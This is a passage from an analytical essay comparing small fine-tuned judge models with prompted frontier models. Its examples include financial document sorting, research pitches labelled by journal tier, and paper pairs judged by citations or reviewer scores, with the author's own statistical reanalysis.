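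The jump from 50% to the mid-70s supports this explanation, because the models had not changed. The small difference between model generations also supports it, because a more capable model has no more information about a private standard. GPT 5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2, despite costing 43% more.

The last 6.5 points are harder to explain. Bridgewater's experts had already written down what they could, so the gap may come from preferences they could not put into words. Bridgewater's version of the study credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". But the researchers did not report training a model on public financial text for comparison, and some of the tasks do not seem to require proprietary labels. An economist at another firm could probably tell whether a central bank is hinting at higher rates. Where the boilerplate begins may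 depend on a house convention, such as whether a page of contact details counts, but learning that convention is not the same as learning an investor's taste.

A specially trained model can also beat the leading prompted models when the task involves no private information. In the database project, the models received the questions and the information needed to answer them, so they could in principle work out the correct query. Zhu and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on their corrected examples. Even before they improved the reward, it scored 88.6% and outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. A lead of a few points on the financial tasks therefore doesn't prove that the other models lacked information.

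Models sometimes ignore information they are given. In a pilot analysis for the same project, this caused 24.2% of failures. For example, one question came with a note that "sodium-free" means a sodium content of zero, but the model searched for foods with less than 5. The prompted models may have ignored some of the investors' instructions in the same way. This would be a failure of judgement, or at least of attention, and a longer prompt might not fix it.

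To separate these explanations, investors from other firms could sort the same documents using the experts' instructions. If they also scored about 78%, the rest of the standard would be private. If they reached 85% or 90%, the prompted models would be missing something that a competent reader can get from the instructions. Another test would show the prompted models some documents that Bridgewater's investors had already sorted. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's commentary on specialised models, mentions a version of this called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant private material and adds it to the prompt.

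If a prompted model has not learned the standard behind the labels, its low score is not evidence that a smaller, trained model can judge as well as a larger one. This applies to any comparison between a trained judge and a prompted one, including those on research proposals labelled by journal tier, where prompted models also do badly. AIA Labs did not report training any of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models on its labels.

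### Cost and how long the lead may last

The trained model cost 13.8 times less per task to run than its rivals. The researchers attribute this to its smaller size, though the prices of commercial models also include any profit their developers make. The figure covers only running the model, not the investors' time or the many training experiments. A firm that sorts more documents will recover those costs sooner.

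Both companies have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, and its *One Year of Tinker*, published in October 2026, is subtitled "Turning Your Expertise into Custom Models". Bridgewater manages other people's money and, according to its page on AIA Labs, is building an "artificial investor". The published results cover only the data Bridgewater cleared for release. The researchers say they see the same pattern on many other internal tasks, but outsiders can't check this. The database project is easier to check because its data and code are public.

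Specialised models have tended to lose their lead quickly. In a Financial Times column, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor (2026) describe how the legal AI company Harvey and Fireworks AI trained Kimi 2.6 on its own correct answers to legal tasks. This improved its performance by about 40% and brought it level with the leading models at an eleventh of the cost. A few days before Harvey and Fireworks published the results, however, Anthropic released a new Opus model that did better. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think Bridgewater's lead could last longer, because a new general-purpose model will not have been trained on the firm's private judgements.

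That protects the trained model from its rivals but not from changes in the news. A judge trained on this year's articles may have learned that tariffs matter and Greenland does not, and a crisis over Greenland would make the second lesson wrong. Translation metrics trained on old ratings seem to have had a similar problem with newer translations. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), by Bridgewater researchers, proves minimum levels of accuracy for models trained by reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and programming. These guarantees apply only to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the distribution of financial news will soon change.

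## Social science proposals labelled by journal tier

Academic editors' decisions already provide decades of labels for research, whereas Bridgewater's investors had to spend time checking labels. Every published paper carries the name of the journal that accepted it, and most fields broadly agree on which journals are best. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used this record to train models to judge research proposals in eight fields. In management, a trained model with 4 billion parameters placed 59.2% of proposals in the correct tier out of four, compared with 38.8% for the best of 11 leading prompted models and 41.6% for a panel of journal editors and editorial board members.

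A journal's tier is a proxy label for the quality of an idea. It reflects a good deal of luck, as well as what editors and reviewers thought of the whole paper, including its execution and writing. The judges saw only a short description of the idea.

### From paper to pitch

A large Qwen model wrote these descriptions from the opening parts of each paper. Each description is a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words that gives the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the general approach and the claimed contribution. It leaves out the detailed methods, the results, the authors and the journal.

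The removal is not perfect. One pitch describes a study of whether hiring managers look down on applicants who list video gaming on their résumés, compared with those who list volleyball. Its last sentence refers to "actual hiring biases", which largely reveals the result. The Qwen model also had instructions to keep the authors' exact terms and not to improve weak framing, so a pitch keeps some of the original paper's style.

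For management, Gong and colleagues sorted 19 journals into four tiers:

| Tier | Journals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 6 | Administrative Science Quarterly |
| Strong | 3 | Personnel Psychology |
| Fair | 5 | Human Relations |
| Limited | 5 | Journal of Managerial Psychology |

The management test has 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test papers all appeared after mid-2025, by which time the models chosen for training had already been released. The management training set has 4,479 other pitches, and the training sets for the eight fields range from 2,094 to 5,593 pitches.

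The researchers used plain supervised fine-tuning. The model reads the instructions and a pitch, and learns to answer with one of four words: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. It writes no reasoning. The verdict is the word to which the model assigns the highest probability among the four. Training Qwen3-4B this way took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

### Results in management

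| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.5% | 55.0% |

OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its two models, but GPT-4.1 is the larger, and fine-tuning it cost about $200, compared with $10 for the nano version. Unlike most of the experiments so far, this one trains small and large models on the same labels. The smallest open model scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-4.1. The gap is five pitches out of 120, and each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so neither model is clearly better on this test once both are trained on the labels.

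The 11 prompted models, the leading ones in March 2026, averaged 31.1%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38.8%, which may overstate its ability because its written reasoning sometimes reproduced parts of the test material. The prompt explained the tiers in terms of novelty and usefulness but included no labelled pitches. Gong and colleagues also tried a prompt that defined the tiers by well-known journal rankings, but it didn't help; the models started listing journals and looking for signs of each one's style.

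The prompted models erred by putting most pitches in the two middle tiers and hardly ever using the lowest. Gemini correctly labelled only 14% of the pitches from "limited" journals.

The human panel had 48 members, who each rated eight pitches and typically spent about two minutes on each. Individually they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote. A second panel of 174 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers did almost as well, at 31.7% individually and 40.8% by majority. Neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted which experts would do better.

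The survey asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, but the researchers scored the answers against the journal's tier, so these figures do not show that a small model judges research better than editors do. An editor who rated a pitch from an elite journal as dull was marked wrong. The experts also rated cautiously. Their majority verdict recognised only 23% of the pitches from top-tier journals, though it was right 63% of the time when it chose the top tier.

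The published counts only partly show how often the trained judges agree with the experts. They cover a combined judge that averages the probabilities from the trained GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30B. On the 89 pitches without a tied vote, this judge and the expert majority were both right on 24 and both wrong on 20. On the other 45, exactly one of them was right, so they disagreed. They therefore chose the same tier for between 24 (27%) and 44 (49%) of the 89 pitches, depending on how often they chose the same wrong tier.

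Low agreement is unsurprising because the experts hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement on the exact tier was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The experts had a roughly similar sense of which ideas were better but disagreed widely about where one tier ends and the next begins.

### Assigning tiers and choosing between pitches

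Prompted models seem to have the same trouble with boundaries. Gong and colleagues gave four models 300 pairs of pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch was stronger, without mentioning tiers.

| Model | Adjacent tiers (150 pairs) | Two tiers apart (100) | Three tiers apart (50) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained | 78.7% | 89% | 92% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 69.3% | 85% | 94% | 78.7% |
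| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 86% | 86% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 69.3% | 79% | 90% | 76.0% |

Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 22.5 points when it assigned tiers but by only 8.3 points when it compared pitches. The main reason is that untrained GPT-4.1 was already halfway from guessing to a perfect score when it compared pitches, but only a tenth of the way when it assigned tiers. The difference in guessing accuracy, which is 25% for tiers and 50% for comparisons, matters less.

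To assign tiers correctly, a model must put the pitches in roughly the right order and put the cutoffs between tiers in the right places. Comparing two pitches doesn't require cutoffs. For example, a model that labels a pitch from an elite journal "strong" and one from a minor journal "fair" gets both tiers wrong, but it would still rank the two correctly in a comparison. Untrained GPT-4.1 made similar errors throughout the test. It labelled 14 pitches exceptional, 49 strong, 57 fair and none limited, so it got all 30 pitches in the lowest tier wrong.

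A simple model of the scores gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a judge gives each pitch a score, that the average scores of the four tiers are evenly spaced, and that scores within a tier vary around the average in a bell curve. Let d be the distance between neighbouring averages, measured in standard deviations of that curve, and let Φ(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle. Then

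P(right about a pair k tiers apart) = Φ(kd/√2)

accuracy on tiers with the best cutoffs = 1.5 × Φ(d/2) − 0.5

Untrained GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on pairs, which corresponds to a d of about 0.63. With well-placed cutoffs, it would have assigned about 44% of pitches to the right tier, rather than 32.5%. The trained version scored 84.3% on pairs, which corresponds to a d of about 0.96 and a tier accuracy of 53%, close to the 55.0% it actually scored. By this rough estimate, about half of the gain in tier accuracy came from learning where the cutoffs are and half from ordering pitches better. GPT-5.2 High's score on pairs would correspond to a tier accuracy of about 46%, higher than the expert majority's.

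The calculation assumes the two tests measure the same underlying scores, which may not be true. Seeing two items together can improve a judge's verdicts, as it did for answers in 47 language varieties, so untrained GPT-4.1 might score below 44% on single pitches even with perfect cutoffs. But knowledge of the cutoffs must explain a good part of the large difference between trained and prompted models on tiers. That knowledge is fairly superficial. Telling a prompted model that a quarter of the pitches belong in each tier, or letting it rank all 120 and dividing the list into four, might supply much of it.

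The trained model's lead on pairs, 253 correct against 236 for GPT-5.2 High, is also less certain than it looks. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would have about a 3% chance of arising, according to the standard test. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each of the 120 pitches appears in five pairs on average. The effect of training on GPT-4.1 itself, a difference of 25 pairs, is more certain.

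Most of the trained model's advantage came from pairs in adjacent tiers, which are the hardest. On pairs with one pitch from the top tier and one from the bottom, GPT-5.2 High got one more pair right than the trained model.

The only trained judge in this test is GPT-4.1, and the researchers report no results for small models, so the test doesn't show whether a 4-billion-parameter model would beat GPT-5.2 High at choosing between proposals. Qwen3-4B assigned tiers at least as well as GPT-4.1, which is a reason to expect a similar score. But training used only single pitches, and a small model may handle an unfamiliar format less well than a larger one.

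### Where the larger model did better

Management is the only field in which Qwen3-4B was the best single model. Each of the other seven fields had its own training data and 200 test pitches:

| Field | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-30B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Economics | 62.5% | 69.5% |
| Communication | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Sociology | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| Political science | 50.5% | 59.0% |
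| Business and finance | 53.5% | 53.0% |
| Public administration | 51.5% | 52.5% |

These figures come from the researchers' analysis of the models' confidence and differ from their headline figures by up to 2.5 points in some fields. The larger model was ahead in six of the seven fields and averaged 64.4%, compared with 58.2% for the smaller one. Each model's result in a single field could be off by six or seven points, but a six-point difference across 1,400 pitches is very unlikely to be chance. The management results alone would wrongly suggest that size doesn't matter here.

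Qwen3-30B has more parameters in total than Qwen3-4B, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than Qwen3-4B uses. Its advantage may come from the additional knowledge that 30 billion parameters can store, but not from more computation per token. The researchers also trained the two models at different learning rates and did not search for the best settings, so some of the difference could be due to the training.

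The small judge still did much better than the prompted models. In economics, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.0%, 16.5 points below Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues tested in May 2026, averaged about 32% over all eight fields. All of these scores are for assigning tiers, so some of the gap may come from the prompted models putting the cutoffs between tiers in the wrong places.

### Written reasoning made the judges worse

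The researchers also trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, to reason before answering, using a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The reward was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other. It was also 0 if the final answer differed from the tier reached in the reasoning. For pitches that a model usually got wrong, the researchers added a hint based on the correct answer, so that the model would have some successful attempts to learn from.

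This took up to a week on eight graphics processors, and the result was 40.3%. That is better than the average prompted model, but well below the 55.0% to 59.2% the models reached when trained to name the tier directly.

Gong and colleagues think that judging research ideas depends on tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words. An editor may recognise a promising question at once and then give reasons that don't really explain the choice. A model that must justify its answer is limited to considerations it can write down, such as whether the question is new and important. A model that answers directly can use many weak associations together, including ones that nobody would think to mention. GPT-5.5's results fit this view, since extended reasoning lowered its average slightly, from 32.3% to 31.2%.

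The Reddit story judges were also less accurate when they reasoned first. But in the experiment on writing in many languages, reinforcement learning with reasoning improved Qwen3-4B, while direct fine-tuning made it worse. Reasoning may have helped there because native speakers can usually say what is wrong with a sentence, so a written analysis leads to the right grade. Some of the reasons a paper ends up in one journal rather than another are not in the pitch, so nobody can explain the outcome in the same way.

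The experiment tests only one way of training a model to reason. At Bridgewater, changes to the training procedure raised a judge trained with reinforcement learning from 73.5% to 84.7% on the same labels, so 40.3% is unlikely to be the best that reasoning can achieve. Direct training is still the sensible thing to try first, because it took an hour and did better.

### Good ideas or familiar journals

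A judge could predict tiers well without assessing ideas. One of the six journals in the top management tier, the Academy of Management Review, publishes theory rather than empirical studies, so a pitch that mentions no survey or experiment may be a strong hint of that tier. The tier below has only three journals, one of which specialises in how people make decisions. A model that learned which subjects, methods and wording go with which journals would get many tiers right but would be useless for telling a good idea from a bad one on the same subject.

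Gong and colleagues reply that if such cues were enough, untrained models would beat chance too, and in management most of them don't. But this doesn't rule out the cues, because an untrained model may recognise that a pitch is about decision-making without having learned to connect that subject with the second tier. Several thousand labelled examples could teach it the connection. The cues would then help only after training, which fits the researchers' results.

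A score near 25% is also not good evidence that a model detected nothing, because a model that gives nearly every pitch the same rating will score about 25% even if it can tell better pitches from worse ones. Untrained Qwen3-30B rated 97 of the 120 pitches exceptional and the other 23 strong. Untrained GPT-4.1 easily beat chance when it only had to compare two pitches.

In psychology, Qwen3-30B found the right one of four tiers for 86% of pitches. This is the best result in the study, but it is suspiciously high. Gong and colleagues argue that even a perfect judge of ideas could not predict journals perfectly, because execution, writing, the choice of reviewers and editors' discretion also matter. Either psychology journals sort papers by their ideas very consistently, or the pitches contain other signs of where the papers appeared. The second seems more likely. Some journals, for example,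 specialise in reviews of earlier research, and a pitch would normally show that a paper is a review.

The researchers' test of judges outside their own field supports the same conclusion. A judge that had learned what makes a research question original and important should keep much of its skill in a neighbouring discipline. The management-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 32.4% in the other seven fields, compared with 58.2% for versions trained in each field. In psychology it scored 32.5%, against 77.0% for the version trained there, even though the two fields overlap enough that the Journal of Applied Psychology is a top-tier management journal. GPT-4.1 kept more of its skill, averaging 37.9%. It scored 43.5% in economics, up from 29.5% without training, so it had learned something that was not specific to management. Fields may also differ in their cutoffs between tiers, which would lower these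 scores even if a judge ranked the pitches well.

In another test, the researchers removed most of the framing by cutting each pitch to a statement of the research question, about 50 words long. They gave these statements to judges trained on full pitches.

| Model | Full pitch | Shortened pitch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 57.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 32.5% | 29.2% |
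| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 25.0% | 30.8% |

The larger model kept most of its accuracy on the shortened pitches, so it cannot have relied mainly on how authors describe gaps and contributions. It may still have relied on subject matter, which the shortened pitches preserve. The smaller model lost almost all the accuracy it had gained from training. The original test did not show this important difference because the two models were about equally good on full pitches.

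The cutoffs between tiers may again explain part of the loss. Given less detail, trained GPT-4.1 put 46 pitches in the lowest tier instead of 21, as if a brief description meant a weak idea. The nano version stopped using the second tier. Either model might have ranked the shortened pitches better than its accuracy suggests. The test did not include the Qwen models, so we don't know whether Qwen3-4B would have failed in the same way. Anyone screening rough ideas of a sentence or two should first check that a small judge trained on full abstracts or pitches works on such short descriptions.

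Training the judges on older papers, from 2015 to 2020, also lowered their accuracy on the 2025 test, from 58.3% to 46.7% for Qwen3-30B and from 57.5% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1-nano. The older training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the drop. The Qwen model trained on it also put about 50% more pitches in the top tier than belonged there. Gong and colleagues conclude that the top journals have become harder to get into, so the model was applying an outdated standard. Changing fashions in research could have the same effect, because a subject that was new enough for an elite journal in 2017 may be routine by 2025, and a judge that had learned to reward it would rate it too highly.

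The researchers could separate these explanations better by training a judge on some of the journals in each tier and testing it on the others. A judge that had learned what good ideas have in common should recognise the pitches from an elite journal it had never seen, while one that had learned each journal's habits would do little better than guess. The researchers could also have experts compare pitches on the same narrow subject from different tiers, to see whether the judge agrees with people when it can't use the subject as a clue.

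### Acting only on the confident answers

A judge that is wrong 40% of the time can still be useful if its users can tell which answers to trust. The probability that a trained model gives to the tier it chooses can serve as a measure of confidence. If that probability is well calibrated, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and average the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In management, the average difference was 7 percentage points for the combined judge and 66 for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, which reported almost complete confidence in nearly every answer and was usually wrong. The human experts were about equally confident when right and when wrong, so their confidence ratings did not help identify correct answers.

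Each judge was much more accurate on the quarter of pitches where it was most confident. Averaged over the eight fields, accuracy rose from 58% to 83% for Qwen3-4B and from 64% to 87% for Qwen3-30B. In most fields, the small model could therefore sort some pitches quite reliably, even where its overall accuracy was not much above 50%. The exception was political science, where Qwen3-4B was right on only 58% of its most confident quarter.

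In management, the combined judge was right about all 12 pitches in its most confident tenth. A judge with a true accuracy of only 78% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the average over three trained models and eight fields, 94.6%, is a better guide.

Agreement between models is another way to find the easy cases. The four management judges all chose the same tier for 51 of the 120 pitches and were right on 36 of those (71%), including all 14 top-tier pitches on which they agreed. But models that learned from the same labels can easily share a mistake, and the four were wrong on half of the 12 second-tier pitches on which they agreed.

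All these figures assume that a quarter of the proposals belong in each tier, which no real set of submissions would match. In the management test, the combined judge put 77% of top-tier pitches in the top tier, along with a third of second-tier pitches and about 8% of the rest. If a funder received 1,000 proposals, of which 50 were top-tier, 100 second-tier and 850 weaker, a judge with the same rates would pick out 38 of the best 50 and about 104 others, so only 27% of its selections would belong in the top tier. That might still be a good first filter, since people would have about 140 proposals to read instead of 1,000. A funder who wanted to act on the judge's ratings directly would have to require much higher confidence, and would miss more of the best proposals.

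Every pitch in the study comes from a paper that a journal eventually published. A real pile of pitches would also include ideas that every journal rejected, and the judges have never been given one of those.

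## Pairs of papers and research ideas

Gong and colleagues trained their judges to place single proposals in tiers and tested only one judge on pairs. Other groups have trained judges of research on comparisons. Some used citation counts to decide the winner of each comparison, some used reviewers' scores, and one group used an individual researcher's ratings. Labels become scarcer as they get closer to one expert's opinion. The largest citation dataset has about 720,000 pairs, while the judge based on one researcher's opinion was trained on 1,600 ratings.

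### Judges trained on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a family of judges called SciJudge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They drew the pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. Both papers in a pair belong to the same subcategory, such as computer vision or quantum physics, and appeared at about the same time. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count, so a paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 28 but not one that had 30. The latest version of the dataset has 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

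The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. Tong and colleagues trained it with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, rewarding only the answers that named the more cited paper. The labels were free, but training took 32 graphics processors for the smallest model and 128 for the largest. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, trained a journal-tier judge on one processor in about an hour.

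The first version of the study tested the judges on 728 pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders:

| Model | Parameters | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 7.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 23.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 62.2% | 83.7% |
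| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 60.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | undisclosed | 72.7% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 75.7% | |

The trained 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored about the same as GPT-5.2, and the 4-billion and 7-billion Qwen judges scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, given a margin of error of about three points on each score. The 14-billion judge scored about five points higher than Gemini. Each larger Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the one before it, but the choice of starting model also mattered. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15 points lower than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

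The scoring rule makes some of the gains look larger than they are. A judge that flips a coin gets 25% under this rule, and one that always picks the first paper gets zero. The smallest model scored 7% before training, so it was mostly choosing by position. Much of its 65-point gain came from dropping this habit, which has little to do with science. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B started well above 25%, so their gains of about 15 points are a better guide to what models learned from the citation labels.

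The rule also lowers the scores of the commercial models to an unknown extent. For another purpose, Tong and colleagues had three prompted models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5, vote on each pair. Each model saw the papers in one random order, and the majority was right 84.4% of the time. That figure is not comparable with those in the table, because voting cancels some errors and using a single order makes the test easier. But someone who could afford three large prompted models might do about as well with them as with the best trained judge.

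On the later version's new test set of 1,000 pairs, accuracy across the size series ranges from 61.9% to 82.7%. The prompted GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 81.6%, within the margin of error of the best trained judge. The top trained score hardly changed, so the new pairs don't seem much easier, and most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is probably real improvement. Prompted models can improve at this task without special training because the kinds of paper that scientists cite are public record, unlike the preferences of Bridgewater's investors. The prompt also specifies exactly what every model should predict.

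### Later papers and other fields

A judge could score well by remembering which papers became famous. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues tested the judges on 2025 papers, using citation counts from July 2026. They analyzed the two Qwen3 models separately on 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after both models had been released. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.6% to 80.4% and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.6% to 81.4%. Neither model could have seen these papers before, so memory doesn't explain the improvement.

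Transfer between fields was weaker. In the first version of the study, training Qwen3-30B only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics from 59.4% to 65.8%, a third of the gain from training on all fields, which took it to 78.7%. In mathematics, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 63.9%. The smaller amount of training data, about a tenth of all pairs, can't be the main reason, because this judge scored only 4 points below the one trained on all fields in computer science, compared with 13 points below it in physics. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept about four-fifths of its gain in physics, although some of that gain came from answering more consistently across the two orders in which each pair was shown.

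Biology was a harder test because the training data had no papers from bioRxiv, the biology preprint server. On 160 pairs from bioRxiv, Qwen3-4B rose from 53.1% to 56.3% and Qwen3-30B from 65.0% to 70.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so neither gain is certain. The trained Qwen2.5 judges improved steadily with size, from 42.5% at 1.5 billion parameters to 68.1% at 32 billion. A small judge trained on one literature may be of little use in another, and a larger one seems safer.

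### Citations and fashion

Citations measure attention, and fashionable subjects get more of it. A mediocre paper on a popular topic can get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. A judge trained on citations might then learn which topics are popular, and using it to choose research projects would push even more people towards those topics.

The researchers pair papers from the same subcategory and period so that a judge gains nothing by knowing that machine learning papers collect more citations than number theory papers, or that older papers have had longer to collect them. This removes the largest differences in citations, but not those caused by fashion within a subcategory, which can be strong.

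In one of the study's own examples, the 30-billion judge compared two papers posted a week apart in July 2025, one on a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models and the other on generating varied training data. It correctly picked the first, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than methods of producing data, which change quickly. That may be a sensible view of the two topics, but it doesn't assess how good either paper is. For 245 additional test pairs, Tong and colleagues match papers by the similarity of their abstracts, so a judge has much less to gain from the topic.

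The test on new papers also partly rewards choosing fashionable subjects. A paper from autumn 2025 had seven to eleven months to collect citations before the count. To win a pair in computer science or physics, it needed a lead of at least 32 citations, which few papers gain so quickly unless many people are already working on the same subject. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss papers whose influence comes late and that their categories are coarse. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and they measure impact by citations. By that definition, favoring fashionable subjects is not an error, so only a comparison with experts can show whether citations are a good substitute for their opinions.

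### How far citations agree with reviewers

Tong and colleagues made one such test from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. The citation-trained judges had to pick the paper that reviewers rated higher. Qwen3-4B scored 79.1%, up from 65.3% before training, and Qwen3-30B scored 87.7%, up from 76.8%. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models scored about 85%, and the smallest scored 73.7%.

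These figures suggest close agreement with experts, but on very easy pairs. The researchers first removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or were unsure. They then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the remaining papers for each year, and paired papers from the higher-rated half of these with papers from the lower-rated half. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

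A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the judge's scores and the reviewers' scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. Then

accuracy on random pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

accuracy on top tenth against bottom tenth ≈ Φ(3.51r / √(2 − 1.66r²))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x, and 3.51 is the average distance between the two groups in standard deviations. An accuracy of 87.7% on the extreme pairs corresponds to an r of 0.43 and an accuracy of only 64% on random pairs. The 4-billion judge's 79.1% corresponds to 60%, and the untrained 30-billion model's 76.8% to 59%. The removal of disputed papers means that even these estimates may be too high, while the rule about both orders works in the other direction.

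On this estimate, citation training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's agreement with reviewers from 59% to 64%. Some of that gain could come from having seen the same papers in training. The ICLR papers date from 2017 to 2026, and many ICLR papers are also on arXiv. The researchers say they removed the papers in their main test from the training data, but they don't mention doing so for this test. A model that had learned that a paper was heavily cited would have a good idea of how reviewers had rated it.

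An earlier judge trained on citations did worse. In *NAIPv2*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested their previous model, which has 8 billion parameters and predicts a citation score adjusted for field and time. On 1,029 ICLR submissions from 2025, its predictions correlated at only 0.183 with reviewers' scores, or about 56% accuracy on random pairs. Zhao and colleagues concluded that citations were the wrong label for quality and trained a new model on reviewers' scores.

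### Learning from reviewers' scores

Reviewers' scores are expert labels, but each one rates a single paper, and a 6 does not mean the same thing in every year or subject. Zhao and colleagues therefore grouped 24,276 submissions by topic and year and used the scores to compare papers only within a group. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model scores each paper separately.

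The researchers also used the confidence ratings that reviewers give with their scores. They treated each score as an uncertain measurement of the paper's quality, assuming less error when the reviewer was more confident, and combined the scores into one estimate. Using this estimate instead of the plain average raised the correlation from 0.385 to 0.432.

These are the main results, with each correlation converted into an approximate accuracy on random pairs by the formula above:

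| Judge | Correlation with reviewers | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, trained to predict citations | 0.183 | 56% |
| 8 billion, trained to predict review scores | 0.237 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.315 | 61% |
| 8 billion, reads both papers and picks one | 0.351 | 62% |
| 8 billion, scores papers separately, trained on pairs | 0.432 | 65% |

Replacing citations with reviewers' scores improved the small model only a little, and it still did worse than ChatGPT. Most of the gain came from training on pairs. Grouping the pairs by topic and year added less, since training on ungrouped pairs already gave a correlation of 0.400. So the earlier model's weak result is not mainly evidence against citations, and Tong and colleagues may have had better results with citations partly because they trained on comparisons.

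*NAIPv2* provides weaker evidence about model size than it seems to. It lists a 70-billion-parameter reviewing model with a correlation of 0.267, no better than the 8-billion version of the same model. But Zhao and colleagues copied those figures from earlier work. The rows for both versions are also identical to those for two unrelated systems that prompt Gemini, so at least one set must be a mistake.

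Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, reached almost the same accuracy with a different method. Their judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reads two titles and abstracts and reasons before choosing. They trained it on pairs of ICLR papers whose review scores differed by at least 1.5 points. At test time, it compared a twentieth of all possible pairs, and they combined its verdicts into one ranking. The ranking put 64.5% of pairs in the same order as the reviewers did. Models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu reached 58% to 61% when prompted to compare papers in pairs, using a method from *From Replication to Redesign* that needs no training.

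The closest rival to Zheng and colleagues' model was DeepReview, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write full reviews, which scored 64.2%. They report an average improvement of 21.8% over DeepReview, but nearly all of that comes from measures other than pairwise accuracy, especially one that rewards ranking the best papers in the top 20. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepReview scored 60.4%, so doubling its size added nearly four points.

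Reasoning written by another model seems to have helped here. Zheng and colleagues first trained their judge to imitate explanations of why one paper was better, then used reinforcement learning. Without either step, the judge ranked 52.9% of pairs correctly. Imitation alone raised this to 61.6%, reinforcement learning alone to 60.2%, and the two together to 64.5%. Imitating explanations made the judges of Reddit stories worse, but those judges had no reinforcement learning afterwards to correct any faults the imitation had introduced.

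### Where GPT-5 stays ahead

In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a judge of research ideas rather than papers. They took 11,164 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, and had a language model summarize only each paper's aim, main advance, methods and experimental design. The summaries hide the results and most differences in writing style. Reviewers had scored each paper overall, and for contribution (how useful the work would be to others) and soundness (how solid its reasoning and methods were). The researchers shifted the scores so that each conference had the same average. In each pair, the paper with the higher adjusted score counted as the better one.

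They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 15,000 pairs of papers on similar subjects. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family saw the correct verdicts and wrote reasoning that led to them, and the smaller models learned to produce both. The test had 269 pairs of papers that were not in the training data:

| Judge | Overall rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, untrained | 51.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
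| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
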